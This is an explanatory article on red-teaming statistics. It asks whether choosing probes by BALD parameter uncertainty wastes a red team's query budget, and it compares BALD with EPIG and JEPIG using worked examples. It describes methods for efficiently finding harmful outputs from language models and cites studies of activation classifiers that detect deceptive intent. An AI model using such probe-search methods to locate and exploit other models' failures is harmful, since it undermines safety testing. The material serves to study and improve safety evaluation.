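# Does choosing red-team probes by parameter uncertainty waste the budget?

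## What is choosing a red-team probe by parameter uncertainty?

Red teaming means attacking an AI system to find out where it behaves harmfully. The red team sends one input after another to the system, called the *tested model*, which stays fixed throughout. Each input is a *probe*. A *judge*, either a person or a classifier, decides whether each response is harmful, and the team records this decision as the *verdict* (in statistics, the *label*). Probes usually come from a *pool* of candidates that the team has taken from old conversations, written by hand or generated with another language model.

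Probe pools are large, and each query takes time and money. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single output can take seconds to generate and that reliable assessment often needs paid raters or expensive language-model judges. A full evaluation across several models and datasets can take thousands of dollars and days of computing. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) took dialogue probes from pools of 63,000 to a million utterances. Its budget for the largest pool was 20,000 queries, or 2% of the pool.

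BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, is a standard statistical method for choosing which 2% of probes to run. The team keeps a statistical model of how the tested model behaves and runs the probe whose verdict should most reduce the team's uncertainty about the statistical model's parameters.

### The query loop

A team that queries at random makes no use of what it has already found. Suppose the tested model has just given harmful answers to three requests framed as fiction. The team now has a fair idea of what a fourth would produce, and it should be able to use that knowledge when it picks the next probe. The tool for this is a *surrogate*: the tester's own statistical model, fitted to past verdicts, which predicts the verdicts on probes that the team has not sent. A surrogate is cheap enough to run over a whole pool. The loop then goes as follows:

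1. Fit the surrogate to the verdicts so far. At the start these come from a small random sample.
2. Score the remaining probes with an *acquisition rule*, a formula for how useful each verdict would be.
3. Send the probe with the highest score to the tested model and collect the judge's verdict.
4. Add the probe and its verdict to the record, and return to step 1.

Lee and colleagues ran a loop of this kind against chatbots and image generators. For the chatbots, the judge was a classifier that scored each response from −1 to 1, with scores above 0 counted as offensive. The surrogate was a Gaussian process, a model that puts probabilities on whole functions and predicts similar scores for similar inputs. On a pool of a million utterances, one version of the method found more than three times as many offensive responses as the baselines. Huang and colleagues also used a Gaussian process, which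 they fit in advance to results from other models.

Lee and colleagues score a probe by its *expected improvement*, roughly how much more offensive its response is likely to be than the most offensive ones so far, and penalize repetitive probes. Huang and colleagues use separate rules for estimating an average and for finding failures. Neither group uses BALD, but a team that preferred it would only need to change step 2 of the loop.

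In every version, the same probe can fail on one attempt and pass on the next, because language models usually generate text with some randomness. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) calls a prompt's underlying chance of failure per response its *latent failure probability*. A prompt with a latent failure probability of 2% will pass ten attempts in a row about 82% of the time. A sensible surrogate therefore predicts a probability of harm for each probe, and some of the uncertainty about the next verdict is due to chance.

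### Posterior, entropy and mutual information

The surrogate's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions, and θ denotes one complete setting of them. These parameters belong to the tester's model and are separate from the weights of the tested model, which an outside red team normally never sees.

A few hundred verdicts will rarely determine θ precisely. Many different models could have come from the same training data, as Walmsley, Smith and colleagues (2019) note in *Galaxy Zoo*, a paper on classifying galaxies with neural networks. A Bayesian tester keeps all the candidate settings of θ and gives each a probability. The probabilities before any verdict are the *prior*. When a verdict arrives, the tester multiplies each setting's probability by the chance of that verdict under that setting, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The updated probabilities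 are the *posterior*, which measures how plausible each setting is given the verdicts so far. To predict the verdict on a new probe, the tester averages the predictions of all the settings, weighted by the posterior.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and four equally likely options have two. A verdict that is 95% likely to be "harmful" has about 0.29 bits. A certain outcome has none.

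The *mutual information* between two unknowns is the average amount by which learning one lowers the entropy of the other. It is zero when the two are unrelated. It is also symmetric, so on average a verdict gives as much information about θ as knowing θ would give about the verdict.

### The BALD score

The BALD score of a probe x is the mutual information between θ and the verdict y on that probe. The most direct way to write it is as an expected fall in parameter entropy:

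BALD(x) = H(θ) − average over y of H(θ | x, y)

Here H(θ) is the entropy of the current posterior, and H(θ | x, y) is the entropy after the tester adds verdict y on probe x. The tester does not know y in advance, so the average weights each possible verdict by the probability the surrogate currently assigns to it.

Because mutual information is symmetric, the same number comes out the other way round:

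BALD(x) = H(y | x) − average over θ of H(y | x, θ)

This second form is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues named the rule in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) and preferred this form for practical reasons. The first form requires a new posterior for each possible verdict on each probe, so choosing one query from a million probes with two possible verdicts takes two million updates. The second form needs only the current posterior and the entropies of yes-or-no outcomes. The first form is also not well defined for a Gaussian process, where θ is a function with infinitely many dimensions.

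The second form also explains the word "disagreement". The score is high when each setting gives a confident prediction but the average prediction is uncertain, which can happen only if the confident predictions conflict.

In a simple example, the surrogate has only two possible settings, each a hypothesis about the tested model. The model complies with harmful requests framed as fiction under hypothesis A and resists them under hypothesis B. The tester thinks A and B are equally likely, so the parameter entropy is one bit. A probe that frames a harmful request as fiction has a 0.95 chance of getting a harmful response under A and a 0.05 chance under B. The average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of one bit, while the prediction under either hypothesis alone has an entropy of about 0.29 bits. The probe's score is the difference, about 0.71 bits.

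The first form gives the same answer. If the verdict is "harmful", the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.95, and the entropy over the two hypotheses drops from one bit to 0.29. If the verdict is "harmless", the probability of B rises to 0.95 and the entropy drops by the same amount. Sending the same probe again would give much less information, about 0.17 bits, because the tester already has a good idea of which hypothesis is true.

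Other probes, with the same two hypotheses still equally likely, come out like this:

| Chance of harm under A | Chance of harm under B | Entropy of the average prediction (bits) | Average of the two entropies (bits) | BALD score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

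The tester is equally unsure of the verdict in the top three rows, yet the scores fall from 0.71 to 0. When the chance of harm is 0.5 under both hypotheses, a harmful verdict is equally likely whichever is true, so seeing the verdict does not change the posterior. The probe in the bottom row will almost certainly draw a harmful response, which matters to a red team, but its BALD score is zero because the response would not help to tell A from B.

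### Reducible uncertainty and chance

The subtraction in the second form separates two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from not knowing θ, and more data can in principle reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance and remains even when θ is known. A rule that used only the entropy of the average prediction would mix the two and keep choosing probes whose outcomes are close to a coin toss. Houlsby and colleagues showed that this entropy-only rule did poorly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points along the boundary between two classes, because it didn't account for the noise. On data without noise, the rules with and without the subtraction are equivalent.

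However, whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which queries are available. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) studies the same pair of hypotheses with two kinds of input, an informative one like the fiction probe and one whose label is a fair coin flip under both hypotheses. If all the labels come from coin-flip inputs, the informative input's score stays at 0.71 bits no matter how many arrive. A single label on the informative input would remove most of it. A red team that picks its own probes can therefore reduce its uncertainty, as long as the pool contains an informative probe.

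The score is also an estimate, because the surrogate has to simulate unseen verdicts. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) tested its accuracy using simple models that allow exact calculation. BALD was often a poor guide to how far predictive uncertainty would fall in the long run. It better estimated how much information the next observation would give about the parameters. That quantity is arguably more useful for a rule that chooses one query at a time, but it is still information about parameters.

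### From Lindley to neural networks

The idea dates back to 1956, when the statistician Dennis Lindley used Claude Shannon's theory of communication to measure how much information an experiment provides about unknown parameters. He had in mind experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Choosing a probe fits this scheme well, with the probe as the experiment and the verdict as its outcome.

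MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, brought this approach to machine learning, where a learner can choose which data points to collect. MacKay considered three things the learner might want information about and derived a criterion for each. All three criteria assume that the true explanation is among the hypotheses considered, which MacKay thought might be their main weakness. The same concern applies to surrogates. If the tested model's failures follow a pattern that no setting of θ can express, the scores will be precise but based on the wrong model.

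Houlsby and colleagues then made the parameter version practical for classification, and later researchers applied it to neural networks. An exact posterior over millions of weights is impractical to compute, so they approximate it with a modest number of sample models. One way is to train an *ensemble*, several copies of a network from different random starting points. Another is *dropout*, which switches off a random subset of the network's neurons on each run, so that one trained network yields many slightly different ones. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) trace the use of dropout with BALD to work by Gal and colleagues in 2017 in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*. With either method, the tester runs every sample model on a candidate input, computes the entropy of the mean prediction, and subtracts the mean entropy of the individual predictions.

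These approximations depend on choices that have little to do with the evidence. Walmsley and colleagues set their dropout rate at 0.5 by convention, and say a higher rate would on average have given higher uncertainty estimates. Young proves that an ensemble's spread can shrink to zero while real uncertainty remains, and that under other training conditions the spread reflects the random starting points. BALD scores from a neural surrogate are therefore best treated as a rough ranking of probes.

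### What the score leaves out

Houlsby and colleagues consider it an advantage that information-based rules do not depend on the decision at hand or on particular test data. Someone training a model may not know in advance what it will be used for, or may want it to serve many purposes. In those cases, it is reasonable to seek general knowledge of the parameters.

A red team usually knows its purpose, such as estimating the rate of harmful responses to realistic prompts or giving developers a varied list of failures to fix. The BALD formula includes neither aim. Swapping the words "harmful" and "harmless" in the worked example leaves every score in the table unchanged. Walmsley and colleagues faced a similar problem in their work on galaxies, and warned that the images most "informative for the model" are not necessarily those most "informative for science".

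Queries can be scored by the information they give about predictions instead of parameters. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, set Lindley's measure beside a similar one for predictions, and Bickford Smith and colleagues turn that idea into an acquisition rule, EPIG (expected predictive information gain). BALD, which scores queries by parameters, remains a natural default because a tester who knew θ exactly would have the best predictions the surrogate can offer. But a limited budget is never enough to learn all of θ, so a red team needs to know whether the part it learns is relevant to harmful behaviour.

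## Does BALD respond to internal variation that never shows in behaviour?

Two neural networks can have different weights and still give the same output for every input. Exact BALD scores do not waste queries on such differences, because they measure only what a label can reveal. Some common approximations to BALD do waste queries on them, as do some rules that score a network's internals directly.

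### Whose parameters?

"Parameter uncertainty" could mean uncertainty about the tested model's weights, the surrogate's parameters, or the weights the tested model might have had if its developers had trained it again.

A developer who holds the tested model's weights knows them exactly, so the weights have zero entropy and every probe has a BALD score of zero with respect to them. The developer still doesn't know which probes will draw harmful responses, because in practice they can only find out by running the model. An outside red team doesn't know the weights, but there are too many for it to maintain a posterior over them.

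The parameters that matter in the query loop are the surrogate's, and hypotheses A and B in the worked example were two settings of those parameters. The surrogate can be much smaller than the tested model. For example, *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to choose test inputs for the 70-billion-parameter version.

A developer can also build a distribution over weights that the tested model might have had, using ensembles, dropout or the *Laplace approximation*. The Laplace approximation puts a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights and makes it wide in directions where changing the weights barely affects the fit to the training data. A high BALD score then means that different plausible training runs would have led to different responses. The tested model came from only one run, so it might refuse a probe every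 time even if five of ten retrained models would comply.

Disagreement between hypothetical retrained models can still hint at failures. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a Bayesian model the mutual information equals the expected *regret*, meaning the error beyond that of the best possible predictor. Error here is log loss, which penalizes a model for giving the true label a low probability. Disagreement should therefore point to errors when most of the error comes from gaps in the training data. On a set of small photographs with about fifty human labels each, regret made up 69% of the total error and ranked the images almost exactly as total error did. On a collection of harder image datasets, training on the full spread of human answers instead of one label per image cut regret's typical share of the error from 59% to 37%, and regret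 became a weaker guide to where the errors were.

Those figures describe true regret, which sample models can only estimate. Paplhám and colleagues also cite work by Jiménez and colleagues in which such methods captured part of the variation between retrained models but none of their bias. This gap is serious for a red team because if every training run would have produced a model that complies with some harmful request, the retrained models agree and a probe for that request scores close to zero.

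### Why invisible parameters earn no score

From here on, θ again means the surrogate's parameters. Suppose θ has two parts, a and b, and b never affects any label. Writing I for mutual information, the chain rule splits the score in two:

BALD(x) = I(y; a, b | x) = I(y; a | x) + I(y; b | x, a)

The first term is the information the label gives about a. The second is the information it gives about b to a tester who already knows a. Given a, the label has the same probabilities whatever b is, so seeing the label cannot change that tester's beliefs about b. The second term is therefore zero, and the score is the same as if b did not exist.

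The argument does not require a and b to be independent. If the tester believes they tend to go together, a label can shift beliefs about b by shifting beliefs about a. In the chain rule, that information appears only in the first term.

Suppose that hypotheses A and B in the worked example each come in a thousand equally likely versions, which differ internally but predict the same verdicts. The parameter entropy rises from 1 bit to about 10.97 bits. A verdict on the fiction probe lowers it to about 10.25 bits, so the score is still 0.71. Of the 10.97 bits, 9.97 concern which version is correct, and no number of verdicts will reduce that uncertainty.

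Real networks have many such versions. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) defines a *weight-space symmetry* as a change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every input. The simplest symmetry swaps two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their connections. The output stays the same because the next layer sums its inputs, and the order of a sum doesn't matter. A layer of ten units has 10! orderings, or about 3.6 million, and *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (2023) multiplies these factorials across layers to get a minimum number of equivalent settings. Under a prior that treats the ten units alike, their ordering adds about 21.8 bits to the parameter entropy without changing any BALD score.

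A second symmetry involves ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, illustrate it with a network that has a single hidden unit:

f(x) = w₁ · ReLU(w₂x)

With an outgoing weight w₁ of 2 and an incoming weight w₂ of 3, an input of 1 gives 6 and an input of −1 gives 0. Doubling the incoming weight to 6 and halving the outgoing weight to 1 leaves the output unchanged for every input. For positive incoming weights, the function depends only on the product of the two weights. This product corresponds to a in the proof, and how it is split between the two weights corresponds to b.

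Redundancy can still affect BALD scores through the prior. A tester who sets a prior on individual weights also sets one on the product of those weights, perhaps without meaning to, and beliefs about that product affect predictions.

### When approximations break the result

The proof assumes an exact posterior, so its result can fail under the Laplace approximation. In the one-unit network, the weight pairs whose product is 6 lie on a curve. The Laplace approximation spreads probability along the line tangent to that curve at the trained weights (2, 3). A sample at (3, 1.5) on this line has a product of 4.5 and gives a different function, so the tester sees disagreement along a direction in which the true posterior has none. Roy and colleagues call such directions "incorrect" degrees of freedom and say they are why the method tends to fit even its training data poorly.

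A common remedy is to replace the network with a straight-line approximation around the trained weights. Moving from (2, 3) to (3, 1.5) then changes the predicted output by 3 × 1 − 2 × 1.5, which is zero, as it should be. But the result still depends on which of the equivalent settings training reached. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, trained one network to classify images of clothing and made 20 rescaled copies with identical outputs. When they fitted a standard Laplace approximation of this kind to each copy, the predicted probabilities differed by as much as 0.26 between copies. The largest difference fell to about one in a million after they first rescaled every copy to a common form.

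Pal and Rai measured predicted probabilities and did not compute BALD scores, but BALD depends on the same uncertainty estimates. A Laplace surrogate could therefore rank probes differently after a change that leaves every verdict the same. It is less clear how often this happens in practice, because Pal and Rai used random rescalings as a stress test, and some larger image networks were already close to the standard form after ordinary training.

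An ensemble avoids this fault, because two members that differ only in the order of their hidden units make the same predictions. But its estimates have other problems. Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth (2024), in *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning*, trained digit classifiers on 10 examples and then on 10,000. With ensembles and dropout, much of the uncertainty classed as irreducible after 10 examples had disappeared after 10,000. With the Laplace approximation, the supposedly irreducible uncertainty grew on many test images. BALD estimates the reducible part, so its scores are wrong when uncertainty is wrongly divided between reducible and irreducible.

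### Redundancy that does show in labels

In their 2023 paper on EPIG, Bickford Smith and colleagues say that neural networks can have substantial redundancy in their parameters, and that this weakens the link between parameter uncertainty and predictive uncertainty. This is consistent with the proof because their claim is about predictive uncertainty "on inputs of interest". A parameter can have no effect on those inputs and still affect labels elsewhere. Such a parameter is part of a, and the BALD score fully counts information gained about it.

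In their example, the surrogate is a Gaussian process. The tester wants predictions for inputs between 0 and 1, but queries the points M, 2M, 3M, up to M². With M = 10, the queries run from 10 to 100. Each gives about half a bit of information about the function, for a total of about 5 bits. But the nearest query is 9 units from the interval, and at that distance the correlation is e⁻⁸¹, or practically zero. As M grows, the information about the function goes to infinity, while the information about the predictions goes to zero.

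Every one of those bits shows up in a label. The same could happen to a red team whose pool contains garbled text or requests in a language that none of the product's users speak. How the tested model handles such probes is real behaviour, and a surrogate may have a lot to learn about it. For red teaming, this kind of redundancy is a bigger concern than swapped hidden units, which do not affect an exact score.

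### The choice of label

Whether a parameter is invisible depends on what the judge records. A label cannot give more information than its own entropy, so a harmful-or-harmless verdict caps the BALD score at 1 bit. If the team also records which of five formats the response uses (prose, bullet points, numbered steps, a table, or questions and answers), there are ten possible labels and the cap rises to log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. By the chain rule, at most 1 bit concerns the verdict, and the other 2.32 bits can only be about format.

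The extra detail can change which probe BALD chooses. Suppose the tester knows that the response to the earlier fiction probe will be in prose. The second probe is an innocent request for packing advice. The tester is certain the response will be harmless, but has five equally likely hypotheses about which format the model always uses for such advice.

| Probe | Score when the label is the verdict (bits) | Score when the label is verdict and format (bits) |
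|---|---|---|
| Harmful request framed as fiction | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Request for packing advice | 0 | 2.32 |

The tested model, the surrogate's beliefs and the pool are the same in both columns. Recording the format makes the packing request the better query by a factor of three, even though its response will certainly be harmless.

A more detailed label can also help. Five grades of severity would raise the cap as much as five formats, and a team that cares about severity would want that information. The safest approach is to include only what the team wants to predict in the label and store everything else separately.

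Labels also depend on the judge. If the surrogate has a parameter for how strictly the judge treats borderline responses, BALD gives higher scores to probes likely to draw such responses, because their labels provide information about the judge's strictness. That strictness has no effect on the tested model's behaviour.

### Surrogates that read activations

A developer, or a red team with full access, can give the surrogate the tested model's *activations* as well as the text of each probe. Activations are the numbers that the model's internal units produce while it processes a prompt. Researchers usually call a small classifier trained on activations a "probe", but the term *activation classifier* avoids confusion with the inputs that a red team sends.

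Activations carry information about safety. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), activation classifiers can detect high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier and with less compute than classifiers that read text. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built six safety datasets and found that the classifiers' error falls predictably as the monitored model and the number of labels grow.

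A red team may have hundreds of harmless verdicts and only a few harmful ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this kind of imbalance on spam and dishonesty. With one to ten positive examples, training with many negative examples worked better than training with equal numbers. On the dishonesty task, it raised the best classifiers' chance of ranking a random dishonest response above a random honest one by about 5.5 percentage points. They drew their examples at random, so the study does not show whether choosing examples with an acquisition rule would have required fewer labels.

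The proof still holds when the surrogate takes the tested model's activations as input. The tested model is fixed, so its activations are known, and only the parameters of the classifier on top are uncertain. The 2024 paper by Bickford Smith and colleagues likewise notes that when any fixed network turns inputs into features, BALD reduces to the information that the label gives about the final classifier. Two prompts with very different activations therefore get the same score if their labels are expected to give equal information about the classifier.

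But activations do change what the surrogate has to learn. Suppose a linear surrogate predicts a numerical harm score from two internal features, with noise of variance 1. The first feature tracks dangerous content, and past labels have reduced the variance of its weight to 0.01. The second responds to an unusual dialect, and its weight still has a variance of 1. A prompt that activates only the first feature, at strength 1, has a BALD score of about 0.007 bits, while one that activates only the second at the same strength has a BALD score of 0.5 bits.

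Suppose that dialect has no effect on harm, so the true weight of the second feature is zero. The surrogate still gives a high score, because the proof covers only parameters that cannot affect the label under the surrogate, and in this surrogate the second feature's weight can. One query on the dialect feature lowers the next score to 0.29 bits, and nine queries lower it to 0.07. Nine queries is not many for ruling out one feature, but some of Tyagi and Heimersheim's classifiers use 1,024 features, and a team could spend its whole budget finding out that most of them are irrelevant.

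No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test BALD on a language model's activations for red teaming. The closest work chooses prompts by other rules. In *AcTracer*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) group test prompts by their activations in a middle layer and sample more from groups with variable results. Their method estimated average performance most accurately in 26 of 32 model-task combinations. It did less well on some truthfulness tests, including one with Llama 2 where three of the five competing methods beat it. One explanation they offer is that a general summary of the activations can miss signals related to truthfulness.

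Useful predictions may not require full access to the model. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* ranked prompts that had passed five attempts, using only their text and embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning). The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of the hidden failures found for a Qwen model and 18.7% of those for a Gemma model, compared with the 10% expected from a random tenth. An experiment is still needed to compare surrogates built on text with surrogates built on activations, using the same acquisition rule and number of queries.

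### Rules that score internals directly

Some rules score a network's internals instead of the label. *Neuron coverage*, a method from software testing, counts how many units a set of tests pushes above a chosen threshold. A prompt that activates a new unit raises the count even if the response is what the tester expected. Coverage therefore does reward internal variation that never shows in behaviour. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) describes its use on transformer language models as "largely unexplored".

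*Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning* (Osman, Merrett and Middleton, 2026) used simple statistics of activations, such as their mean, variance and largest value, to choose worked examples for a prompt. These statistics correlated only weakly with how much an example helped, at most 0.33 in any setting. This suggests that raw activation statistics are a poor substitute for using labels to learn which internal features matter. However, choosing examples for a prompt is a different task from finding failures, so the result doesn't rule out activation scores for red teaming.

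A gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. A tester might rank probes by the gradient's length, but that length can also change when the function does not. In the one-unit network with weights 2 and 3, the gradient at an input of 1 has a length of about 3.6. Doubling the incoming weight and halving the outgoing one increases the length to about 6.1 without changing the function. In a larger network, such a rescaling raises the scores of some probes more than others, because different probes activate different units. The order in which the team sends its probes could then depend on a detail of the weights that doesn't affect any response.

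## How can a probe score highly and say nothing about safety?

A red team can run a probe with a high BALD score and learn nothing about the behaviour it is investigating. This happens when the verdict depends mainly on surrogate parameters that don't affect that behaviour.

Suppose the team only wants to know whether the tested model complies with harmful requests framed as fiction (hypothesis A or B). The surrogate has another unknown, about prompts made of random characters. Under hypothesis C the judge flags 99% of the replies to such prompts as harmful, and under hypothesis D it flags 1%. The team thinks C and D are equally likely and independent of A and B. The random-character probe then has a BALD score of 0.92 bits, against 0.71 for the fiction probe. A team that follows BALD sends the random characters first and learns nothing from them about fiction.

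### Splitting the score

Let the target T be whatever the team wants to know, such as the failure rate on realistic prompts or the verdict on a future prompt. The derivation assumes only that, once θ is known, T and the new verdict y give no information about each other. This holds when T is a function of θ, and also when T is another verdict, as long as chance affects the two verdicts independently.

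The chain rule splits the information that y gives about θ and T together, and it works in either order:

I(y; θ, T | x) = I(y; θ | x) + I(y; T | x, θ)

I(y; θ, T | x) = I(y; T | x) + I(y; θ | x, T)

Under the condition, I(y; T | x, θ) is zero, so the top line reduces to the BALD score. Setting the two lines equal gives

BALD(x) = I(y; T | x) + I(y; θ | x, T)

The term I(y; T | x) is the information the verdict gives about the target quantity T. The term I(y; θ | x, T), the *nuisance information*, is what someone who already knew T would still learn about θ from the verdict. If T is the choice between A and B, the fiction probe's 0.71 bits are all about the target, and the random-character probe's 0.92 bits are all nuisance information. BALD gives the tester only the sum of the two terms for each probe.

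Nuisance information shows up in labels, unlike the order of a network's hidden units, and a more accurate posterior would not remove it.

The general result is older than BALD. *Optimal experimental design*, a survey by Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), cites a 1979 theorem by José Bernardo about functions of the parameters. An experiment gives as much information about the function as about the parameters if the function is one-to-one, and less otherwise. An experiment usually gives less information about predictions than about parameters because, as *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* points out, the parameters typically can't be recovered from the predictions.

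The split also depends on which T the team picks. Suppose the tester knows that the model fails on exactly one of two equally common kinds of prompt, but not which one. A single query identifies the failing kind and gives 1 bit about θ. The whole bit is useful if T is the verdict on a future prompt, but none of it is useful if T is the overall failure rate, because that rate is 50% either way.

### Expected predictive information gain

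EPIG takes T to be the label of a random input of interest. The tester chooses a *target distribution*, which describes the inputs on which correct predictions matter. With x* for an input from that distribution and y* for its label, the score is

EPIG(x) = average over x* of I(y; y* | x, x*)

This is the amount by which the verdict on x should reduce uncertainty about the verdict on x*. Applying the split to each x* and averaging gives

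BALD(x) − EPIG(x) = average over x* of I(y; θ | x, x*, y*)

Mutual information is never negative, so EPIG never exceeds BALD.

To estimate EPIG, the tester runs a set of sample models on the probe and on a sample of target inputs. Each model gives a probability of harm for the probe and for each target. For each target, the tester multiplies the two probabilities within each model and averages the products over models to get the joint probability that both verdicts are harmful. The other three combinations work the same way. If the joint probabilities equal the products of the separate averages, the verdicts are unrelated and that target adds nothing to the score. With K sample models and M target inputs, the computation for yes-or-no verdicts grows with K × M, compared with K for BALD. Neither method requires retraining the surrogate for each possible verdict.

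Bickford Smith and colleagues show that the probe with the highest EPIG score is the one that should leave the lowest log loss on target inputs, according to the surrogate's own predictions. Their method needs examples of target inputs but no labels, so a red team could use real user conversations as targets even if privacy rules stop it from sending those conversations to the judge. When no such sample exists, they suggest drawing targets from the pool. A red team that did this would treat the pool's irrelevant prompts as prompts of interest, in proportion to how common they are.

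### Why the gap overstates the waste

BALD minus EPIG is usually larger than the number of wasted bits, because EPIG measures information about a single future verdict, and chance affects that verdict too.

Suppose the only target input is the fiction probe's own prompt, sent again later. The two verdicts agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so one verdict gives 0.55 bits of information about the other. The BALD score is 0.71 bits, and the gap between them is 0.17 bits when calculated from unrounded values. Yet the whole BALD score concerns the choice between A and B, which is what the team wants to know. The gap equals the information that a second query on the same prompt would add about that choice.

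More noise widens the gap between BALD and EPIG. If the chance of harm is 0.7 under A and 0.3 under B, BALD is 0.12 bits and EPIG is 0.02 bits. The gap makes up more than five-sixths of the BALD score, yet none of it is irrelevant information.

EPIG is therefore better for ranking probes than for measuring how much of its budget a team wasted. To measure waste, the team should choose a T with no randomness of its own, such as each target prompt's underlying probability of harm.

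### Many target labels at once

Another way to shrink the gap is to ask what a probe reveals about many target labels jointly. Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021), in *Test Distribution—Aware Active Learning*, call this the joint expected predictive information gain, or JEPIG. With Y* for the labels of a whole set of target inputs X*, it is

JEPIG(x) = I(y; Y* | x, X*) = BALD(x) − I(y; θ | x, X*, Y*)

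The subtracted term is the parameter information that remains after the tester has seen all the target labels. In the fiction example, JEPIG is 0.55 bits with one target label, 0.64 with two and 0.69 with three. It approaches the full 0.71 as more labels average out the noise. For any set of targets, JEPIG lies between EPIG and BALD.

Computing the subtracted term exactly would mean retraining the surrogate for every combination of target labels. Kirsch and colleagues approximate it by training a second model on the first model's predictions for the target inputs, then subtracting the second model's BALD score from the first's. They favour EPIG for choosing one query at a time and say that JEPIG may be faster for choosing batches.

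JEPIG takes little account of how common each kind of target is, so a team that uses it needs a clean target set. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 target inputs are fiction prompts and one is a stray string of random characters. The random-character probe gives 0.86 bits about that one label, so its JEPIG is 0.86, higher than the fiction probe's 0.71. EPIG divides the 0.86 bits by 1,000, so the fiction probe scores far higher, at about 0.55.

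Both ideas go back to MacKay's 1992 paper, *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*. MacKay's total information gain is now called BALD. The mean marginal information gain is an early version of EPIG that averages over a fixed set of inputs instead of a distribution and assumes a Gaussian posterior. The joint information gain corresponds to JEPIG. MacKay set the joint version aside because it is equivalent to BALD for linear regression with constant noise. Kirsch and colleagues think MacKay dismissed it too soon, since the two scores differ when the pool contains inputs unlike the targets.

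### Infinite information about the wrong inputs

In the Gaussian-process example introduced earlier, the tester wants to predict the function between 0 and 1 but queries the points M, 2M and so on up to M². Every function value has a prior variance of 1, and the noise in each label also has a variance of 1. Each label therefore has a variance of 2 and gives ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit, of information about the function.

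Neighbouring queries are M units apart, so their function values have a correlation of e^(−M²) and their labels are nearly independent. Together, the labels give almost M/2 bits. No set of M queries can give more than M/2 bits in this model, so ranking sets by BALD would put this one near the top. Ten queries between 0 and 1 would score lower because their labels give overlapping information.

The closest point of interest is 1, which is M − 1 units from the nearest query. The information about the function's value there shrinks very quickly:

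| M | Information about the function (bits) | Information about its value at 1 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 5.0 | less than 10⁻⁷⁰ |

Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that the information about the function grows without limit while the information about the predictions goes to zero. They write each quantity as the logarithm of a determinant and bound the determinants with the Gershgorin circle theorem, which implies that a matrix's eigenvalues lie close to its diagonal entries when the other entries are small. The second limit holds because the covariances that link the labels to the interval shrink faster than exponentially, while the number of labels grows only in proportion to M.

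This example proves that a high BALD score does not guarantee any improvement in prediction, but it does not show that real pools are this bad. It depends on a surrogate in which distant inputs are almost unrelated, and on a pool that extends far beyond the region of interest.

### The same problem in experimental design

People who plan physical experiments faced this problem long before red teams did. Their solution was *goal-oriented* design, which chooses measurements for what they reveal about the outputs a decision depends on. *Risk-Aware Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) contrasts this with classical criteria, which choose measurements to concentrate the posterior over the parameters as much as possible.

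Feng and Marzouk (2019), in *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design*, give a small example with an exact solution. An experiment produces two measurements of two unknowns, θ and η. The experimenter cares only about θ and has a dial d that runs from 0 to 1:

y₁ = d × θ + noise

y₂ = (1 − d) × η + noise

Turning the dial up makes the measurement of θ clearer and the measurement of η fainter. Both unknowns have a prior variance of 1, and each measurement has noise of variance σ². The information about both unknowns together is

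½ log₂ [(d² + σ²)((1 − d)² + σ²) / σ⁴]

and the information about θ alone is

½ log₂ (1 + d²/σ²)

Feng and Marzouk give d = ½ as the best setting for learning both unknowns together, but the best setting for θ alone is d = 1. With σ² = 0.01, d = ½ yields 4.70 bits in total, of which 2.35 concern θ, while d = 1 yields 3.33 bits, all about θ. An experimenter who maximizes total information therefore ends up with a variance of 0.038 for θ, almost four times the 0.0099 that d = 1 would leave.

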